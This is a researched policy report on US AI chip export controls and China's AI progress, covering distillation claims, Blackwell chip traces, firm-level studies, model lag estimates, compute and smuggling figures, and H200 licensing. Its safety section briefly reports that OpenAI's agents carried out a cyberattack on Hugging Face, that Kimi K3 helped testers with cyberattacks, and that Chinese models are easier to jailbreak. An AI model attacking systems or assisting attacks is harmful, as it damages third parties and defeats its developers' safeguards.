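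Allen considers the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often replied that they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. That could also happen by accident, since DeepSeek trained on text from the web, which contains many pages of ChatGPT's writing. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, including about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would add up to only about 0.01% of the text it used to train V3, though a small amount of well-chosen data can still matter in the last stages of training. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

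If the claims are right, part of DeepSeek's efficiency depended on American models that had taken far more computing power to build. Its costs would then be better evidence of how cheaply a follower can keep up than of what it costs to get ahead. Chip controls don't stop distillation, because a developer can collect a model's outputs over an ordinary internet connection. Allen compares the worst case to a drug industry without patents, in which companies would have little reason to pay for research that others can copy cheaply. A lead in chips may therefore produce a smaller lead in models than one would expect from the hardware alone.

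### Traces of Blackwell chips

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. It found traces of the chips in six models released since April: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. All six are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

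The method relies on the random numbers that a model starts with:

1. Before training, software fills the model with random numbers that it calculates from a starting value, the seed.
2. The software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores the chip has. As Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* explains, Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.
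3. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched.
4. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts to find those that reproduced the surviving numbers.

According to Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*, DePue's group tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. For V4-Flash, the researchers also ran the process on a real Blackwell chip. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 could not reproduce them.

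Outside checks have been limited. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but did not name them. By mid-November the group's public files lacked the data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and no outside team had repeated all the tests on physical chips. The only alternative the group could identify was specially configured AMD hardware, which the United States also restricts. The group ruled it out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the other models.

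The traces show which chips created the starting numbers. A developer could have created those numbers on a Blackwell chip and then trained the model on other chips, though it would have had little reason to. The group also estimated that five training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. This estimate is much weaker because it depends on assumptions about how long and how efficiently the chips ran. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers were not confident in it.

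The traces also don't show where the chips were. Mahadik notes in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to send Blackwell chips. Using them remotely appears to have been legal until BIS restricted remote access, four days after Mahadik's report came out. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using others in Thailand.

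If the finding holds up, V4 and Kimi K3 no longer count as evidence that Chinese developers can keep up without the best chips. Those developers had learned to save computing power and still made the effort to get Blackwells, which supports Liang's and Allen's view that chips matter. The finding would also weaken the case of those who support the controls, because thousands of restricted chips would have reached the companies the controls were supposed to hold back.

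Access seems to have varied among Chinese developers. The newest models the group examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and StepFun still had traces of Hopper chips. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* adds that the method can't tell one Hopper chip from another, so these companies may have used H800s from before the 2023 ban, H200s, which Washington now allows, or H100s, which it has never allowed.

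## Statistical studies of Chinese firms under the controls

Huawei and DeepSeek are famous because they did well despite the controls, so they are a poor guide to other Chinese companies. To estimate the typical effect, economists compare many firms or developers that US policy affected with others that it didn't.

### Open AI software around four US policy events

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, asked whether Chinese developers turned to open AI software when the US tightened its rules. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can copy, or "fork", each other's projects to adapt them. They counted weekly forks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

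Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. For an invented example, suppose that BIS puts some Chinese firms on its Entity List and leaves similar firms off it:

| Patents per firm each year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed firms | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Similar unlisted firms | 80 | 120 | +40 |

The listed firms gained 30 patents a year, but the unlisted firms gained 40 over the same period, so listing seems to have reduced each listed firm's patenting by 10 a year (40 − 30). The two groups don't need to start at the same level, but the method assumes that the listed firms would also have gained 40 if BIS had not listed them. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the listing, but they can't confirm that the groups would have continued to do so without it.

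Jin and colleagues used American developers as the comparison group. After the four events, weekly forks of software for large language models rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. To rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub, they also compared the two groups on software unrelated to language models. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted computing power.

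These results are only suggestive, because Jin and colleagues guessed each developer's country from the time of day, assigning forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's records use, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 in the weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release alone could have caused a burst of forking.

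The study also found that, after 2022, China published more papers relative to the United States on saving computing power, for example by compressing models. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but the study compared numbers of papers rather than shares, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly anyway.

Chinese companies also released many more open-weight models after 2022. Jin and colleagues suggest that the controls made open models more valuable, because developers can run and improve them without depending on a foreign supplier. But they claim only an association, and Beijing had encouraged open innovation since 2015. If they are right, the controls led Chinese developers to release more of their models openly, while also giving them more reason to hide their hardware.

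### Lost sales and new suppliers

Most studies of Chinese firms examine the Entity List rather than the 2022 chip rules. The chip rules applied to buyers throughout China, so they left no clearly unaffected Chinese firms for comparison. BIS adds firms to the Entity List in batches, and researchers can compare each batch with firms not yet listed.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied 149 listed firms from 2012 to 2024. The three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its total assets by 36%. Listing did not significantly change the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can pay its debts. They conclude that listing shrinks firms but does not usually put them out of business.

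The conclusion about survival is uncertain because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing, which excludes any that quickly collapsed. Albertson and colleagues also could not observe whether firms moved business into new companies that BIS had not listed. If firms did, the loss of revenue could be smaller than 58%.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined both the Chinese buyers and their American suppliers, using records of which companies supply which up to the third quarter of 2023. The table shows how Chinese firms changed in the three years after BIS put them on its restricted lists, compared with other Chinese firms. The percentages are calculated from the study's coefficients, and the ranges reflect two versions of the comparison.

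| Outcome for listed Chinese firms | Change |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with American suppliers | +70% to +76% |
| New relationships with Chinese suppliers | +49% to +60% |
| American share of suppliers | −25% to −28% |
| Chinese share of suppliers | +34% to +35% |
| Total number of suppliers | No significant change |

Listed firms therefore replaced the American suppliers they lost, at least in number. They also seem to have bought more from other countries. The revenue of suppliers in allied economies such as Japan, Taiwan and the European Union rose by 14–17% after BIS listed one of their Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which kept selling advanced lithography machines to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted them.

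These figures count relationships and don't measure the quality of what a firm buys, so a firm that replaces an excellent American component with a mediocre Chinese one still looks fully supplied. The Chinese results also rest on only 211 yearly observations of listed firms.

American suppliers lost an average of 2.5% of their stock market value after BIS listed a customer, or $130 billion in total across 156 companies. Their revenue fell by 8.6% relative to similar exporters. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared that these customers would be listed next or would resell to listed firms. A Chinese company could thus lose its American suppliers without being listed, which gave it a reason to look for Chinese ones. This supports the claim that controls encourage self-reliance well beyond the listed firms.

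### Research by American and allied chip companies

Lost sales could narrow the American lead if suppliers responded by doing less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign of such a cutback at thirty leading chip companies, all from the United States and allied countries. It grouped the companies by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected the company, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

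After the 2019 Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30% among both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 rules, it rose by 68% among affected companies and 27% among the rest. The controls are unlikely to have caused this 41-point difference, because the affected companies sold AI chips or the technology to make them, and the AI boom would have helped them more than other chip companies under any export policy. CSIS lists the boom and new government subsidies among its explanations. The study shows that research spending kept growing under the controls, but not how much these companies would have spent with free access to China.

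### Whether listed firms innovate more

Studies disagree about how the controls affected Chinese innovation. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) found 182 BIS-listed firms in a global patent database and studied those listed between 2013 and 2019. They matched these firms with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after they adjusted for quality by counting the later patents that cited each one.

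The fall came mainly from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed somewhat more patents after listing, apparently because they filed in more years. The damage therefore seems to come as much from losing American collaborators as from losing components. The study is an uncertain guide to the chip rules because those rules mostly restrict goods and it covers only listings that came before them.

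Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly among unlisted firms "upstream", in fields whose inventions the listed firms' fields build on. Patents fell "downstream", in fields that build on the listed firms' work. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found a similar split. US sanctions hurt the listed firms and those downstream, while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. These upstream gains are the best statistical evidence that controls can backfire, and they match the case of Huawei, which began investing in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources after it lost foreign suppliers.

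Other research finds that the targeted firms themselves innovate more. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies in which listing raised firms' patenting, innovation performance or R&D intensity. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain items with possible military uses. Chinese firms exposed to the rule raised their research spending by roughly 50% and filed more patents.

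R&D intensity is misleading here because it is research spending divided by revenue. If a firm earns 100 million yuan and spends 10 million on research, its R&D intensity is 10%. If its revenue then falls by 58%, to 42 million, and it cuts research spending to 8 million, its R&D intensity rises to 19%. The 50% rise after the 2007 rule is harder to dismiss because it refers to actual spending.

### Strong firms, subsidies and patents

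BIS tends to list important firms. In the MITRE data, the average listed firm had about five times the revenue of the average unlisted one before its listing. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing listed firms with similar unlisted ones, but they can match firms only on what they can observe, such as past sales and patents. BIS may have listed a firm because of a promising project that did not yet show up in either. A study that missed such projects would understate the harm from listing. In the invented example, if the listed firms would have gained 60 patents without the listing, rather than 40, then the listing reduced their gain by 30 patents rather than 10.

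Subsidies could bias the results in the other direction. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes massive public investment and rules that steer government purchases towards Chinese products. If Beijing funds a firm because the United States listed it, the extra research is an effect of the listing, but if Beijing had already planned to support the firm, a study could wrongly attribute that research to the listing. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from research spending alone.

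Patents are also a better measure of effort than of capability. A patent on a chipmaking method doesn't show how many working chips a factory gets from each wafer. Citations help identify important inventions, but Cao and colleagues used them only for patents filed with the American, European and international offices. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), 1% of patents filed in China are also filed in the United States, so measures that rely on foreign filings can miss most Chinese work.

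Firms also file abroad for commercial reasons. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese technology companies filed fewer patents overseas because the American market was shrinking for them. Filings by American applicants in China also fell, by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields. Patents also require publishing the invention, which a sanctioned firm may prefer not to do, so a fall in patents could reflect more secrecy rather than less research.

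### Firms' research and national progress

The studies agree more about the controls' effects on business than about their effects on innovation. Listing breaks ties between Chinese and American companies, and listed firms turn to Chinese suppliers. When studies find gains in innovation, the gains are often among the listed firms' suppliers rather than the listed firms themselves.

Higher research spending by sanctioned firms could mean that the controls are speeding up Chinese technology, or that firms are designing replacements for components they can no longer buy, which may only bring them back to where they started. Han and colleagues found this second pattern in fields where Chinese and American technology had grown apart. Chinese firms in those fields produced more patents but were less productive and less profitable.

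Research can also move from one Chinese firm to another. Suppose listed and unlisted firms each spend 100 on research as a group, and the listed firms then hire engineers away from the unlisted ones. Spending rises to 120 among listed firms and falls to 80 among unlisted firms. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of +40, although China as a whole still spends 200.

The method can also miss a real acceleration in research. If the controls led Beijing to raise research funding for listed and unlisted firms alike, spending might go from 100 to 150 in both groups. The controls would have raised research spending by 50 percent, but the estimated effect would be zero because both groups increased by the same amount.

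## Measurements of the gap and of each side's effort

Studies of individual firms can't show how far China as a whole has fallen behind, so researchers also compare the two countries' best models, computing power and spending. Some of these figures measure the gap and others measure each country's effort. A country can make a large effort and still fall further behind, or keep up with little effort.

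### The lag in months

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

Converting scores into months of lag takes some judgement, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in September, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The Chinese model's lag is 11 months if measured from the lower-scoring American model, but 3 months if measured from the higher-scoring one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores. In this example, a straight line between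 the two American models reaches 145 in May, which gives a lag of 7 months.

The US Commerce Department tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2025 it rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones (CAISI 2025). After testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Each side has an interest in its own figure, because a large gap makes the Commerce Department's export controls look effective and a small one helps DeepSeek attract customers.

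The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measured only skill in cyberattacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. The two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

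| Tester | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
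| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 against closed models, cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure describes open-weight models rather than countries, though the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. A lag measured in months can also be misleading. Epoch AI notes that the average gap was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. When the frontier jumps, a follower immediately falls many points behind, but its lag in months stays short because the model it matches is still recent.

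Stanford University's 2026 AI Index makes the gap look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the Index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Converting this percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. On a test the top models have nearly mastered, a model a year behind may score only a few points lower.

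### Shares of the world's computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner instead of location. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, a falling share, while Google alone owned roughly 25%. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

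*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier estimated the US share at about 75% and China's at 15%. It covered only a sample of large systems, so the difference between 15% and 10% may not be a real decline.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. Peak speed doesn't reflect weak software or slow memory, so this method probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

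Individual sites differ as much as national totals do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Rented and smuggled chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that smuggled chips would have made up another 7%. These forecasts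 predate the November 2026 rule on remote access.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also puts rental at about a fifth of Chinese compute in November 2026, but at a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, since rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. Its April estimate of rental's share of all Chinese compute was more than a third, so these figures can change a great deal when the model behind them changes. Cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the total to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Individual contracts sometimes become public, such as Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis describes.

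Smugglers have even more reason to hide their numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approaches the problem from both ends of the trade:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, then allows for false allegations and chips that never reached China. This gives a middle estimate of 530,000.
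- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the amount each one sells, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives 700,000.

Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

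Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips. The Institute for Progress's figure of 7% is consistent with this because the total is growing. The institute forecast 8.8 million for 2027, and 660,000 is about 7% of that.

### Spending and the pace of releases

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) compares the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years. That is an average of about $160 billion for each of the four American companies and about $18 billion a year for Alibaba. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP.

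Chinese state money fills only part of the gap. Besides the national chip fund, Beijing has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund with robotics as a key target, but that money will also go to technologies other than AI and will take years to spend.

China could be racing as hard as the US while spending less. Chinese companies can't legally import the best chips, so the controls hold down their spending. They also have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a Chinese developer could be straining its budget more than an American one that spends ten times as much.

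Chan thinks China is mostly pursuing different AI goals from the United States. In his view, its policymakers want inexpensive AI throughout the economy, especially in factories and robots, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. China's push to replace foreign chips is easier to connect to American policy. Chan notes that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023.

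The pace of model releases gives little indication of when each rule took effect. BIS issued its October 2022 rule before ChatGPT was released, so there is no earlier series of Chinese chatbots for comparison. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within two months of the December 2024 rule. While the US government was blocking H20 sales in the spring of 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 and DeepSeek updated R1. But developers plan training runs and obtain chips months ahead, so even effective controls would not stop releases immediately.

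The November 2026 rule may have a clearer effect. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu is already late with GLM-5.5, which was due in November, but the rule can't explain much of that delay because it had only just taken effect.

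### Safety work

Concordia AI, a group that reports on AI safety in China, counts Chinese papers on the risks of the most advanced models. The monthly number rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. This is a sign of growing interest, but without a count of all Chinese AI papers, we can't tell whether safety is getting a larger share of researchers' time. There is also no matching American figure.

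Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with at least one release over the past year. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish long safety reports with their main models. Publishing tests doesn't guarantee safe conduct, though. In 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Chinese safeguards seem weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied without resistance when British and American government testers asked it to help with cyberattacks. Chan adds that Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules. Racing could be the cause, but so could Chinese regulation, which long focused on political content.

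### Why a large compute gap produces a small lag

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. If training costs fall fourfold each year, the rate Amodei gives, a sixteenfold disadvantage should mean a lag of two years. A lag of 6.5 months fits a disadvantage of only about twofold, so a factor of about eight remains unexplained.

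Rented and smuggled chips explain some of it, unless the sixteenfold figure already includes them. Together they roughly double what Chinese companies have through legal purchases and domestic production. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. If it did, these chips may matter even more for the best models, such as K3.

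Efficiency and distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models) also contribute, and their effects are hard to separate. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used roughly an eighth of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about eight months older, and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, eight months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.6. Moonshot therefore did about three times better than the trend, through its own engineering, distillation, or both. The Institute for Progress calls distillation a key factor. Chan thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to original methods in Chinese developers' published papers.

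If extra chips cut the disadvantage by a factor of two, and efficiency and distillation together cut it by a factor of three, it would fall from 16-fold to about 2.7-fold. That corresponds to a lag of eight or nine months, close to what CAISI measured. Without the extra chips, the predicted lag would be more than 14 months. These are rough calculations from one pair of models, but they suggest that several modest factors together could explain the measured lag.

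The benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can prepare for well-known tests, and a model trained on another model's outputs may learn familiar tasks better than unfamiliar ones. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. In July 2026 it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Yet UK AISI's other cyber tests had put Chinese models only four to seven months behind, so the measured gap depends on the choice of test even within one field.

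Finally, the compute gap may not have had its full effect yet. Chinese developers trained many of their models on chips from before the 2023 rule, and American companies have not yet trained models in most of the data centres they are paying for in 2026. If this explanation is right, the lag should grow over the next year or two. CFR suggested in the spring of 2026 that the gap might already be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. However, UK AISI measured a narrower gap than before.

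DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 keeps pace with American models, China will depend less on rented Nvidia chips than most analysts now assume.

### American companies' closest rivals

At the end of 2025, the leading American companies were much closer to one another than to any Chinese developer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference within the margin of error. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four flagship models between 13 November and 11 December, so a developer that delayed a release by a month for more testing risked falling behind another American company.

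On average, the four large American companies each planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as Microsoft spent in 2025, even though China's lag had not clearly shrunk. Chinese AI firms earn so little that these companies compete for customers mostly with other American firms. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in the Korea Times that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, even though the strongest pressure on them seems to come from each other.

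None of this rules out a Chinese influence on American spending. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and Chan notes that some American start-ups now build on them, which puts pressure on prices. Customer demand also accounts for some of the spending on data centres. A stronger test would compare how American companies changed their budgets after a surprising Chinese release, such as R1, and after one from an American rival.

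If competition among American companies determines how fast they move, lengthening China's lag from seven months to twelve would do little to slow them. To slow down, they would need an agreement among themselves or a federal rule. Fear of China could still matter, because it gives politicians a reason not to impose such a rule.

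## Loosening and tightening in 2025 and 2026

Washington changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times in 2025 and 2026, and China's responses can help show whether the controls drive its push for self-reliance. If they do, renewed sales should weaken that push, because Chinese companies would go back to Nvidia and order fewer Chinese chips. If Beijing wants its own chips for other reasons, sales should make little difference. Sales could also make little difference if the controls started a push that now continues without them.

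### The H20 and the B30A

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308 to China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* put the cost at $5.5 billion for Nvidia and about $800 million for AMD. In July officials assured both companies that they would get licences.

US officials had insisted during that year's trade talks that the H20 was not up for discussion. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later called the restrictions "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The United States had wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals in return. Beijing therefore had little reason to see the July decision as goodwill, and could reasonably expect that another dispute might stop the chips again.

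John Moolenaar, the Republican head of a House panel on China, objected that the administration was comparing the H20 with the best American chips instead of the best chip China could mass-produce. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he proposed a limit that would stay just ahead of Chinese capabilities. An American chip wins customers from Huawei only if it is better than Huawei's, so sales meant to discourage Chinese chipmakers would also give Chinese developers computing power they couldn't get at home.

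In August 2025 Chinese regulators steered state-backed organisations and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and many buyers cancelled their contracts, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports. Reducing reliance on Nvidia had been a Chinese priority since the first American chip controls in 2022, before the H20 ban, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. That timing fits the claim that denying China chips pushes it towards self-reliance. But officials kept steering buyers towards domestic chips after Washington allowed the H20 again, which casts doubt on the hope that selling China chips can reverse that push.

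In November 2025 the White House refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell design, to China. The Decoder cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the B30A would have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. Beijing was telling companies to avoid Nvidia at the time, but people familiar with the matter said it might have let the B30A in because the chip would speed up training. Officials at China's industry ministry thought Chinese chips could already replace Nvidia's for inference (running a finished model). So Beijing seems to have objected mainly to American chips it thought it could replace.

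### From licence to delivery

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% fee. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to start shipping initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, but it had delivered none by May 2026.

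On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data that seemed to show a much larger trade. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million sellers had asked to ship. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals of about 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, and 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba.

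A licence permits a sale but doesn't show that one took place, and the orders Mathur lists are marked "not shipped" in the data. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. This is consistent with the licence data. Sales then picked up. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

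CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* traces what happened to the chips after Washington approved them. The table combines its figures with the licence data:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s Beijing might approve, July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
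| H200s received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost more than $22 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile is much smaller than CNA's sources said.

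### What Beijing allowed in

Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 but never banned it outright. After Trump's announcement, officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they would need, and considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. The Information, cited by CNA, reported that in July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. Nvidia confirmed in an August filing that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

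This policy deprived China of a lot of computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chip production in 2026. Even if the stockpile is half as large as reported, a government that cared only about catching up this year would have allowed the chips in. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress in AI now to depend less on the United States later.

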